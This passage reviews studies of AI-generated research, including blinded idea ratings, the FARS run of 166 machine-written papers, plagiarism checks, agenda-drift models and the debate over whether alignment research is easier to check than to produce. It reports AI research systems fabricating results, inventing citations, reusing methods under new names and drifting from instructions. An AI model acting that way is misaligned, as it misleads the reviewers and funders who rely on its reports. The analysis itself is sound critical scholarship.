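Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked whether experts would rate an LLM's ideas as highly as those of other researchers. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language, each proposed a new way of prompting a language model on one of seven topics, such as making its answers more factual. The team compared these ideas with two overlapping sets of 49 LLM-generated ideas, one that the LLM had ranked highly and one that a researcher had picked by hand. Then 79 NLP researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from.

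Si and colleagues took unusual care to stop the writing from influencing the scores. All the ideas, human and AI, followed the same template, with headings such as motivation, proposed method and experiment plan. An LLM then rewrote every idea in one style and format, and a member of the team checked that each human idea had kept its content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

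The reviewers still rated the AI ideas as more novel. The ones the LLM itself selected averaged 5.64 out of 10, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. Polish alone can't explain this, because both sets had the same LLM-written style. But other cues, such as length, may have survived the rewriting. The AI ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, and readers tend to find longer explanations more satisfying, though some of the extra words may have been useful detail.

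The comparison also favoured the LLM because, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, it sampled many ideas while each person contributed one. The LLM generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. Most of the human participants came up with their idea on the spot, and on average participants ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

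Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their ratings of an idea's excitement (0.854) and novelty (0.725), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.097). They also agreed with each other less than conference reviewers usually do, probably because they had no results to look at.

### Carrying out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested the ideas in practice by having 43 researchers carry some of them out. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing its source. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. Another 58 researchers, also unaware of the ideas' sources, then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

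| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Change | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas' overall score may have fallen only because the standard was stricter, since Si and colleagues told reviewers to judge the finished projects as short conference papers. That standard applied to both groups, so it can't explain why the AI ideas' score fell three times as much.

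The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the projects were carried out and lower afterwards, but it isn't clear that they were worse. When Si and colleagues treated each review as a separate piece of evidence, the human ideas did significantly better on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall score. But reviews of the same project are not independent. When the researchers averaged the reviews for each project and compared the 43 averages, none of the differences was statistically significant.

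### Did the people doing the work change the ideas?

The AI ideas might have suffered because the people carrying them out altered them. Si and colleagues didn't allow substantial changes to the proposed methods, and asked everyone to record the changes they wanted to make. They found an average of 3.1 changes per AI idea and 2.9 per human idea, all to experimental details such as the choice of dataset or model. One researcher had to drop an experiment because the dataset the LLM had named did not exist. The team stopped one other project because its idea was so vague that the researcher would have had to invent the method. Reviewers rated how closely the finished projects followed the original ideas at 6.42 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ones, and gave both sets of code the same average score.

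Only AI ideas underwent one kind of change. Six of them proposed recruiting people to judge a model's output, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One of these ideas called for native speakers of different languages to rate the results, which an early reviewer thought could be a major contribution. After the switch, a reviewer of the finished project criticised the lack of human ratings. This example suggests that a proposal can earn credit for an expensive experiment that nobody is likely to run. Even without these six ideas, however, Si and colleagues found that the AI ideas' average overall score fell by 2.01 points.

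People given AI-generated ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 hours for people given human ideas, although the first group knew their topics a little better. They didn't know the source of their ideas, so prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain the shorter hours.

Luck in the choice of ideas is probably a bigger problem. Before anyone tried them, the 24 AI ideas averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the earlier study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, slightly below the 5.10 for all the human ideas. If the chosen AI ideas scored high partly because they happened to get generous reviewers, their scores would tend to fall on any second reading. Measured from the averages for all the ideas, effectiveness scores fall by about 1.4 points for AI ideas and 0.3 for human ideas. The difference between the two falls is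 then about 1.1 points instead of 1.8, so the direction of the result is the same but its size is less certain.

### What the reviewers couldn't see

The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. Before the experiments, reviewers often had to assume a method would work. One said the outcome was hard to predict, but the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Once they had results, almost all reviewers considered how well the method performed, and many noticed problems that nobody had raised when judging the idea alone, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods or heavy computing requirements.

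The later reviewers had more of the substance to judge, so this isn't a presentation effect as defined here, but it does show that a well-organised proposal may reveal little about the research that follows. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was carried out was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. With so few projects, a correlation would have to be above about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the early scores could still have some predictive value. The ideas also all concerned prompting, and the AI ones came from a 2024 model, so ideas from newer systems may well hold up better.

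Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested experts' predictions more directly. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers and described each in a standard format without its results. Groups of five NLP researchers judged which method had performed better. The majority verdict was right for 48.9% of the 45 pairs, though with so few pairs the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. A language model trained on the outcomes of earlier research got 64.4% right, so the descriptions probably contained useful clues that the experts missed.

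Wen and colleagues also report that the experts were often wrong when the more mathematical of two ideas was the less effective one. This resembles Eriksson's finding about a meaningless equation, except that here the mathematics was part of the method. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who slightly favours mathematical ideas will do badly on pairs chosen this way. To show that the experts relied too much on mathematics, the researchers would also need to report the experts' results on pairs where the more mathematical idea was more effective.

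### Looking for borrowed ideas

Carrying out an idea shows whether it works, but not whether someone else had it first. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research contained plagiarism and to look for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with the code from the 2024 idea study, four example proposals published in that study, and ten papers by the original AI Scientist.

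The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers part by part). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the earlier papers' authors to check them. Those authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 documents (24%). Including cases where they didn't respond raises the figure to 36%.

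Two of the four published examples were among the confirmed cases. One, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to measure how unsure a language model is of its answers. It closely followed a 2023 paper but changed some of that paper's terms, calling a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". According to Gupta and Pruthi, the reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed the match. Those reviewers did generally pay attention to novelty, since 80 of their 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that an idea wasn't new. But unfamiliar terms make an earlier paper harder to recognise and search for.

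The 2024 study's control for style has a gap, because an LLM can make two proposals equally fluent without changing the names of their methods. A new name for an old method is a presentation cue, so some of the AI ideas' higher novelty scores might have come from new terminology, although nobody has tested this by changing only the names.

Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that telling experts to expect plagiarism may have encouraged them to find it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered an expert's score by at least two points. But those researchers may be quick to see their own work in someone else's. More importantly, the experts didn't examine any human-written proposals. Human researchers also reuse methods without credit, sometimes unknowingly, so the study can't show that AI systems do it more often. It does show that experts notice different things when they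 have a specific reason to look.

### Reviewing 140 papers with their code

The ideas in these studies were mostly proposals, and the AI-written papers that reached workshops in 2025 were few and carefully chosen. FARS, an AI research system built by the company Analemma, provides a much larger and less selective sample. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a public 417-hour run in which the system wrote 166 short machine-learning papers, mostly on topics it chose itself, for about $1,120 each. Analemma published all of them, including the weak ones and the negative results. In the blog post *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?*, one outside reader found that the papers seemed very formal at first glance and had good-looking figures.

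Analemma advertised for volunteer reviewers and received 583 applications. It selected 88 people with reviewing experience, mainly by how well their research matched the papers' topics. The reviewers chose which papers to review, and each paper could have at most three reviewers. Of the 88, 55 produced 282 valid reviews of 140 papers.

Tang and colleagues gave the reviewers each paper's code, experiment logs and raw results, and required them to check its claims against these. The reviewers had to look for eight kinds of problem, including invented citations, results with no apparent source, and methods that differed from the code. Tang and colleagues also told them not to mark a paper down for being short, and to treat a well-tested negative result as a real contribution.

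| Score | Scale | Average | Correlation with overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 0–10 | 3.17 | |
| Presentation | 1–4 | 2.46 | 0.451 |
| Soundness | 1–4 | 2.15 | 0.652 |
| Contribution | 1–4 | 2.00 | 0.743 |

Reviewers could give only even numbers as overall ratings, and 6 was the threshold for acceptance. No reviewer rated a paper above 6, and 17.7% of reviews gave a 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. Only two of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers averaged 6.

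### Were the reviewers impressed by polish?

Good presentation doesn't seem to have swayed these reviewers much. They rated the papers higher for presentation than for soundness or originality, but gave them low ratings overall. They criticised the experiments in 92.9% of reviews and the writing in only 20.2%. Their overall ratings also correlated most strongly with contribution and least with presentation.

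Although the same system wrote every paper, presentation scores varied about as much as contribution scores (the standard deviations implied by the reported distributions are roughly 0.66 and 0.69). This is evidence against the objection that presentation varied too little to affect the ratings much.

The correlations still can't measure a presentation effect, because nobody held the substance of the papers fixed. A clearly written paper may also contain better research, and a reviewer who likes a paper may score it higher on everything. Reviewers may also rate research higher because it is well written, without realising it, as the economists in Feld and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. If so, the scores for soundness and contribution would include some of the effect of presentation.

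The reviewers were also well prepared to look past a paper's polish. They worked on related topics, knew that software had written the papers, and had instructions not to assume good faith. A funder reading a proposal from another field usually has none of these advantages. The low ratings therefore show that people can see past polish under good conditions, but we can infer little from them about how an outside reader with only the PDF would judge the same paper.

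The effect of access to the code and data is also unknown, because no group of reviewers rated the papers without it. An automated reviewer gave the finished papers an average score of 5.00, compared with 3.23 from the human reviewers (averaged by paper). But it may be more lenient, so the difference could have nothing to do with the code.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) made this comparison in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, with a language model as the auditor. The model had to decide whether papers by two AI research systems contained flaws such as reporting only the experiments that did best on the test data. It was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites later figures of 53.7% and 81.5%. Human experts might be better at spotting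 such flaws in the text, but some flaws leave no trace there.

### Problems that the audit found

The FARS reviewers formally reported integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%). The problems they described, not all of which led to a formal report, included methods or comparisons that didn't match the code in 22 reviews, fabricated or untraceable results in 21, and invented citations in 16. Other AI research systems have had similar problems. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes a study in which Beel and colleagues found wrong or invented numbers in four of seven papers by The AI Scientist.

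Reviewers reported an integrity problem in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a 0, but in only 2.0% of those that gave a 6. Tang and colleagues conclude that such problems are concentrated in the weakest papers. That may be true, and a fabricated result is a good reason for a low rating. But reviewers who liked a paper may also have checked it less thoroughly, as Leopold's orthopaedic reviewers seem to have done when the result was positive.

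The audit probably missed some problems. Only 47 reviews reported a problem, and they covered 39 papers, so at least 31 of those papers had only one reviewer who reported any. Some of those papers had no other reviewer, but most of the reviews in the study were of papers with two or three. For example, one paper about making language models more efficient on long texts received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and only one of its three reviewers raised concerns about its code or data. Tang and colleagues say that the audit reliably caught the gravest failures, but nobody has an independent count of failures to check this against. Some of the reported problems could also be mistaken.

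Reviewers were surer of low ratings than of high ones. Their average confidence was 4.30 out of 5 when they gave a 0 and 3.46 when they gave a 6. This makes sense, because one fatal flaw can justify rejecting a paper, while a reviewer who recommends it has to trust the parts they didn't check. It could also mean that the reviewers who understood a paper least were the most generous. Boudreau and colleagues found something similar when medical researchers scored proposals far from their own work.

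### Who ran the review, and how

Analemma built FARS, chose the reviewers, designed the review form and wrote the study. Two of the named reviewers are also among the study's authors. The company had an interest in high scores, so the low average is more credible than a high one would have been. Volunteers may score more generously or more harshly than ordinary reviewers, since some may be enthusiastic about automated research and others keen to find fault with it. They also chose which papers to review and left 26 unreviewed, so the 140 they did review may not be fully typical of what FARS produces.

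The reviewers used a language model for 74.5% of the reviews. They said they used it mostly to polish their wording or summarise, not to judge the paper. But a reviewer who starts from a model's summary might overlook something the summary leaves out, or accept its description of the work. The study doesn't separate reviews that used a summary from those that used a model only for wording, so it can't show whether relying on summaries affected the ratings.

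### Papers with placeholder results

Sometimes a reader can tell from the text alone that a paper's results aren't real measurements. In October 2026, Nihar Shah, a computer scientist who studies peer review and worked with Luo on the audit experiment, listed 20 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 that contained placeholders or similar notes. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, quotes a table caption describing all the numerical results as "hypothetical". Another paper's abstract had a note in place of the main findings.

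Shah found similar preprints. One reported success rates of 100% and 90.6% in its abstract, but the table with those numbers was captioned "Planning scenario, not measured results". Readers wouldn't have needed any expertise to see the problem, but they would have had to reach the table, because the abstract gave them no reason to doubt the claim.

The less serious cases include a few papers that used placeholders for only some of their values. In two of them, Shah couldn't find the missing entries that the text mentioned. He cautions that the notes don't show whether the authors ran the experiments, used AI or meant to mislead anyone. He found the papers with an automated search and checked them by hand, so they are examples rather than an estimate of how common the problem is. They also don't show that reviewers were fooled, because he reported submissions, not acceptances.

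These papers are easy to catch only because they still contain notes such as "Planning scenario, not measured results." Someone could delete such a caption in a few seconds without changing any numbers. Even a field expert might then need to ask for the logs to tell the invented results from real ones.

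## How could a drifted or empty research agenda keep looking relevant?

A funder deciding whether to renew a programme, or a company deciding whether to keep an AI research system running, has to judge a whole agenda rather than a single paper. No study seems to have measured how presentation affects that kind of judgment. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) comes closest. It tracked how the topics of the first 103 FARS papers changed, but its ratings came from an automated reviewer, and it didn't compare different ways of presenting the work. The argument that an agenda could keep looking relevant when it isn't therefore rests on findings about single papers combined with some simple models, which makes it less secure than those findings.

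### From papers to agendas

An outside reader can follow the introduction, where authors usually argue that their work is relevant, but often can't follow the methods, which connect the paper's purpose to what they measured.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had an AI coding agent choose its own questions about societal problems and carry out five studies. One asked whether a new kind of satellite data helps to match wetlands that have similar water conditions. Most people can see why wetlands matter, but the study measured agreement with the labels in a US national inventory, not how the water behaves or whether the result would help anyone who manages a wetland. The wetland paper states this limitation, and the other four papers state similar ones about their own measures. But a reader can't judge how serious the gap is without knowing how good the inventory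 is.

The FARS reviews suggest that a convincing purpose is one of the easier things for software to supply. Tang and colleagues report that nearly all the reviews criticised the experiments, but 57.4% praised the paper's motivation and only 8.9% criticised it. Even among reviews that gave a paper 0 or 2 out of 10, 52.1% praised the motivation. However, a language model sorted the comments into these categories, and a reviewer who calls a paper well motivated may only mean that it gives a good technical reason for trying a method.

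Reviewers see one paper at a time, so nobody has to decide whether a series of papers still serves its original purpose. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that sets out to study the theoretical limits of language models' reasoning and, through steps that are each reasonable, ends up working on benchmarks for prompts instead.

Small changes to a research question add up quickly. Suppose each new question has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it on some numerical measure of content, and the changes are otherwise random. After ten changes, the correlation with the original question is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A reviewer who compared each question only with the previous one would never see a large change.

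Ratings then affect what gets studied next. Researchers tend to continue with topics that have brought them publications and grants, and some AI systems have a similar rule built in. Fujimura's agent scored its own candidate questions for qualities such as impact and novelty and generally chose the one with the highest total. In FARS, an automated check decided which proposals became papers. If the ratings partly reward appeal, the choice of the next question will partly depend on appeal too.

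### Why more reviewers may not help

An obvious response is to ask more people. Suppose that reviewer *i* gives an agenda the rating

*T* + *B* + *e*ᵢ

where *T* is its true value, *B* is a bias that all the reviewers share, and *e*ᵢ is that reviewer's private error. If the private errors are independent and average zero, averaging many ratings removes most of the private error but none of *B*.

Suppose *B* is 0.5 and the private errors have a standard deviation of 1. The private error left in the average has a standard deviation of 1 with one reviewer, 0.58 with three and 0.1 with a hundred. A funder who looked only at how much the reviewers disagreed would be more confident in the average of a hundred reviewers than in the average of three. They would think it was accurate to within about 0.2, when it was too high by about 0.5.

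If a funder only ranks research agendas, it matters little whether reviewers are too lenient towards all of them. A bias that favours some agendas over others does harm, and better prose and positive results seem to create this kind of bias when people judge single papers. Adding reviewers with the same training probably won't help, because they are likely to share the bias, but reviewers with different training may not.

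### Picking the best of 100

A second model shows how much harm such a bias could do. Let each agenda's rating be

*R* + *bP*

where *R* is its relevance and *P* is its appeal, meaning anything else that raises ratings, such as good prose or a striking claimed result. The number *b* is the weight that reviewers give to appeal. Relevance and appeal are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A funder picks the highest-rated of 100 agendas.

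The highest of 100 draws from such a distribution averages about 2.51. Ratings have a variance of 1 + *b*², so the winner's rating averages 2.51 × √(1 + *b*²). On average, relevance accounts for a fraction 1/(1 + *b*²) of that rating, so the winner's expected relevance is 2.51/√(1 + *b*²).

| Weight on appeal (*b*) | Winner's expected relevance | Winner's expected appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 |
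| 0.5 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 2.24 |

When reviewers care twice as much about appeal as about relevance, selection for relevance is weaker, but the winner is still far more relevant than the average agenda, which scores 0. Nobody has estimated *b* for real agendas. The economists rated edited papers only 0.20 standard deviations higher, which suggests that prose alone has a modest effect on field experts, but outside readers may give appeal much more weight.

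In the model, extra reviewers help less when *b* is larger. Suppose each reviewer adds a private error with variance 1. Going from one reviewer to a very large number raises the winner's expected relevance from 1.67 to 2.24 if *b* is 0.5, but only from 1.02 to 1.12 if *b* is 2.

These results depend on relevance and appeal being independent. If their correlation is *ρ*, the winner's expected relevance is

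2.51 × (1 + *bρ*)/√(1 + *b*² + 2*bρ*)

With *b* = 2 and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.90 instead of 1.12, so appeal does much less harm when people who choose good questions also present them well. With a correlation of −0.5 it falls to 0, no better than picking at random, and a stronger negative correlation makes it worse than random. A negative correlation might arise if the problems people most need solved are messy and rarely produce exciting results. LLMs could weaken a positive correlation, as they may have weakened the one between polish and quality.

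### When selection leads to drift

If selection from a fixed set of candidates nearly always favours relevance, an agenda that drifts must be pulled away from its purpose by something else. One possibility is that the candidates get worse. Suppose each round's 100 candidates are variations on the last winner, and their average relevance is 1.5 below the winner's because most changes to a question take it further from its purpose. Selection then has to gain at least 1.5 per round to keep relevance from falling. With *b* = 0.5 it gains 2.24, so relevance rises by 0.74 each round. With *b* = 2 it gains only 1.12, so relevance falls by 0.38.

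If appeal carries over from one round to the next without a similar loss, the winner's rating in the second case still rises by about 4.1 each round. A funder who followed the ratings would see steady progress while the agenda became less relevant. But if the loss were 1 instead of 1.5, relevance would rise slowly even with *b* = 2.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems favour convenient questions. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that automated research loops without an outside source of direction tend to settle on small refinements of whatever already works best. Feng and Liu expect AI agents to favour well-known methods and highly cited papers. In one of Fujimura's early runs, 7 of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The agent was working under limits of that kind and seemed to have taken its topics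 from them.

Fujimura then removed the restriction to computer science, added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and told the agent not to base topics on its resource limits. In the next run, 14 of 15 candidates were about societal problems. So a person can apparently redirect an agenda quite easily, at least before the work starts. Within the new area, however, the agent kept returning to what was available, listing the same set of satellite data in all five final runs and using it in four of the studies.

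These runs didn't build on one another, and Fujimura changed several things at once, so they can't show a decline from one round to the next. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) comes closer to following a single line of work. Experts judged the agents' first hypotheses cogent and interesting, but the agents drifted from their instructions and struggled to adapt when the hypotheses failed. A funder who had rated only the opening proposals would have missed both problems.

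Drift could also happen because appeal is cheaper to produce than relevance. Suppose a team has a fixed amount of effort, *E*, and each unit buys one unit of either relevance or appeal. If it spends *x* on appeal, its rating is

(*E* − *x*) + *bx* = *E* + (*b* − 1)*x*

Moving a unit of effort from relevance to appeal raises the rating when *b* is above 1 and lowers it when *b* is below 1, so a team that wants the highest rating puts either all of its effort into appeal or none. If a unit of effort produces *c* units of appeal, the team switches to appeal when *bc* is above 1. Software that tripled the appeal produced per unit of effort would cause this switch even with *b* = 0.5, because *bc* would be 1.5.

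Real teams wouldn't switch so abruptly, because the first few hours spent on presentation achieve more than the last few. If relevance and appeal both grow with the square root of the effort put into them, at the same rate, a team facing *b* = 2 puts 80% of its effort into appeal. Many researchers also care whether their work is useful, regardless of how it is rated. But the effect can occur without anyone being cynical, because if funders reward the teams that happen to put more effort into appeal, those teams will grow and others may copy them.

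### The spread of topics in FARS

FARS, an AI research system, left an unusually large record of what it chose to study. Its makers gave it nine starting topics, including memory in AI agents, continual learning (learning new things without losing old ones) and alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models. It wrote 72 papers on those topics and 94 on others.

The system's makers had encouraged it to explore beyond the list, so this may not be drift. The largest group of papers outside the list, with 13, was on AI safety and alignment, which arguably matter more to most people than some of the original topics. Tang and colleagues describe the system's guiding principle as expanding the frontier of knowledge efficiently and reliably, and hardly any topic in AI would conflict with that. It is hard to say whether an agenda has drifted without a more specific purpose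 to compare it with.

The spread of topics doesn't show that the research is relevant either, since a paper can be about AI safety without making AI safer. In their integrity audit, the reviewers didn't check whether the work served anyone's needs. If a proposal repeatedly failed the automated check, the system could go ahead with its best draft. The system's rules also excluded experiments that needed people to label data, which may have steered it away from questions that depend on human judgment.

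Drift happens over time, so the order of the papers could reveal more than the total. Pal and Mueller found that broad themes persisted while many narrower topics appeared in short bursts, and that later papers generally got higher scores from the automated reviewer. The model of drift predicts shifting topics with rising scores, but a system that was exploring widely and getting better would produce the same pattern. Human ratings can't have caused the shifts, because the volunteers began reviewing about three weeks after the run ended. The order is approximate, since Pal and Mueller inferred it from the papers' numbers and FARS worked on several papers at once.

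### What an audit can find

An integrity audit may not reveal drift. In each of Fujimura's five final runs, an AI reviewer reran the study, reproduced the reported numbers and gave the draft full marks for verifiability, but these checks couldn't narrow the gap between the inventory's labels and real wetlands.

Checking the reasons for a choice of topic may not be enough. *ForeSci* (2026) tested how well AI agents judge where research should go next. In one case, an agent ranked five directions for research on visual world models, which predict how a scene will change. Its reasoning was easy to trace to the evidence, but it gave evaluation tools low priority because good ones were lacking. The reference answer treated that lack as the field's bottleneck.

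To detect drift, someone has to compare the current question with the original purpose and find out why the question changed. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* suggests separating two cases. In one, accumulated evidence has shown that the original question was badly posed, so changing it is good research. In the other, the new question merely fits what the system was already doing. A measure of similarity between the old and new questions would flag both cases.

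An audit should catch invented results, but research can also be empty when its records are in order. During one of Fujimura's runs, a second AI model pointed out that part of a planned result followed from the mathematics and wouldn't be a finding, and the agent accepted this. When other AI models reviewed the five final papers, they still judged the paper's main answer partly predictable from the study's design in 19 of 20 reviews. Finding this kind of emptiness takes someone who understands the method, and a theoretical paper may have no code or data to audit.

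### The Bogdanov affair

In October 2002 a rumour spread among physicists that Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, twins who had presented science programmes on French television, had earned doctorates and published at least five meaningless papers as a hoax. The papers described the state of the universe at its beginning. The brothers denied that it was a hoax. John Baez, a mathematical physicist who worked on one of the theories they used, thought their work made no sense but that they might well believe in it.

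Baez (2010), in *The Bogdanoff Affair*, cites a paper's claim that the plane in which a Foucault pendulum swings is always aligned with the big bang. The big bang happened everywhere, so nothing can be aligned with it. Baez describes the Bogdanoffs' papers as "superficially plausible sentences containing the right buzzwords in approximately the right order", but concedes that they may look no stranger than any other physics paper to someone outside the field.

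Some of the people who had approved the work were physicists too. One examiner wrote that Igor's thesis "ranks as one of the best I have seen in recent years". *French Physicists' Cosmic Theory Creates a Big Bang of Its Own* (Overbye, 2002) reports that another, Roman Jackiw of MIT, found it "intriguing". In a passage of the article that Baez reproduces, Jackiw says that the thesis showed some originality and some familiarity with the jargon, and "That's all I ask." There was much in it that he hadn't understood. Ignatios Antoniadis, who had approved Grichka's thesis, later told *Le Monde* that he had read it quickly and indulgently, and that its scientific language had hidden an ignorance of basic physics.

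When *Nature* asked theoretical physicists that November whether the papers were good science, few were completely certain. Baez thinks the press exaggerated this uncertainty. Most physicists in the online discussion thought the papers were flawed, although the mathematician Peter Woit remarked that being nonsense didn't much distinguish them from a lot of other work in the field.

The approvals also depended on one another. Igor had failed his first thesis examination, and his advisers agreed that he could have the degree if he published three peer-reviewed papers, so the university was relying on the journals' referees. Baez obtained some of their reports and found that certain referees had been more interested in correcting typos than in checking the logic. He also noticed that the brothers' paper in *Annals of Physics* was almost identical to one in another journal and very similar to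 one in a third. A referee who saw only one of them couldn't have known how much the papers repeated one another.

The brothers succeeded partly for reasons other than polished jargon. Their supervisor said that they had worked for ten years without pay and deserved a diploma, and one examiner said that Igor's work in popularising science had counted in his favour. Nobody rated a plainly worded version of the papers, so the size of any presentation effect is unknown. But a report by France's national research agency, which became public in 2010, suggests there was one. It found that the theses had no scientific value and that it was rare to see "a hollow work dressed with such sophistication".

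### Would the problem come to light anyway?

One objection is that empty research doesn't last, because other researchers can't use its results, its predictions fail, and people stop citing it. The Bogdanov affair partly supports this. The editorial board of *Classical and Quantum Gravity*, which had published one of the papers, learned of the problem six months before the rumour and agreed that the paper should not have appeared. The work had got past referees and examiners, but few physicists had noticed it, and it never looked important to the field as a whole. The blog post *Revenge of the French Intellectuals* says that the brothers never posted their papers to the field's preprint server. By 2007 databases listed six citations of the papers, four of them from the brothers' own work.

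Those signs took years to accumulate, but FARS wrote 166 papers in just over 17 days. Exposure also depends on other people having time to check the work, and researchers disagree about whether checking work is easier than producing it. AI systems could generate citations too. Clune hopes for communities of AI agents that build on each other's discoveries, and a funder might struggle to tell whether the resulting citations meant that anyone else had found the work useful.

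The objection is weaker for a drifted agenda. Its results may be correct, its predictions may come true, and researchers who have drifted in the same direction may cite and reuse its work. It would fail to produce the promised benefit to people outside the field, but that failure is easy to notice only if someone wrote down the promise precisely enough to check.

Another objection is that nobody can reliably tell which research is irrelevant. Number theory had few practical uses for centuries before it became the basis of widely used encryption, so *R* in the model is uncertain when people give their ratings. A funder that cut off every agenda that strayed from its original aims would lose some discoveries of this kind, which is a good reason to pay for some research with no obvious use. But this doesn't justify trusting an appealing introduction, since there is no evidence that agendas with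 one are more likely to prove useful by accident. A funder who supports number theory out of curiosity knows it is a gamble, while one who has read about the importance of wetlands may think the research is likely to help wetlands.

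## Is research easier to check than to produce?

Some AI companies hope AI systems will do much of their safety research while people check the results. Most of this would be *alignment research*, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. If such research is much easier to check than to produce, people could get good work out of systems they don't fully trust. If it isn't, they may approve research that only looks good and then rely on it to decide whether a powerful system is safe.

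### Why checking might be easier

In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, written while he was at OpenAI, Jan Leike (2022) gave "Evaluation is easier than generation" as one reason for his optimism. He considers this a very general principle, and his first examples come from computer science.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of sudoku, which takes a lot of trial and error to solve, although anyone can quickly check a completed grid. In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can also solve quickly. One problem in NP is to find values that make a logical formula true. If the formula has 50 variables, each either true or false, there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations. Checking one combination takes a single pass through the formula, but finding one that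 works can take far longer. With every known method, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

Leike argues that checking is also easier than producing in everyday life. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he extends the claim to academic research. His main evidence is an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. The committees agreed on 77% of decisions, even though he estimates that four reviews take about 12 hours in total, while a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write.

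Some of that agreement is due to chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5% of them (both accepting 6.25% and both rejecting 56.25%). At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means each committee would reject 46% of the papers the other accepted. Two committees can also agree because they share a preference, such as for positive results. Leike concludes only that the principle seems to hold for "the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS", and leaves open whether those papers advance knowledge.

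He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it again. That would be bad for human researchers too, but it doesn't make the research easier to evaluate.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, makes a similar claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who had argued that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong, because in practical research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gives no examples there. He concedes that some of the most important questions about alignment will depend unusually heavily on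 careful reasoning, because experiments won't settle them in time.

### What a buyer might miss

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that the analogy with NP is circular. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the analogy helps only if research is also easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone who can program can write one, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

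A buyer who can't tell whether a program stops can still reject it and ask for a simpler one. Supporters of the hopeful view add that confirming a flaw someone else has pointed out is usually much easier than finding it. But buyers send work back only if they realise that they don't understand it. An outside reader who finds a paper clear and convincing has no reason to send it back, even if they have misunderstood it.

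In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) predicts that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find it worse than it should be in some way he hadn't noticed. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that don't affect sales. He expects the same of research that people delegate to AI, because "the delegator’s incompetence is a major bottleneck". One commenter had the opposite experience with popular products, mostly discovering good features they hadn't known about. Wentworth agrees that his prediction is testable but says testing it would take a lot of expensive research into many different things.

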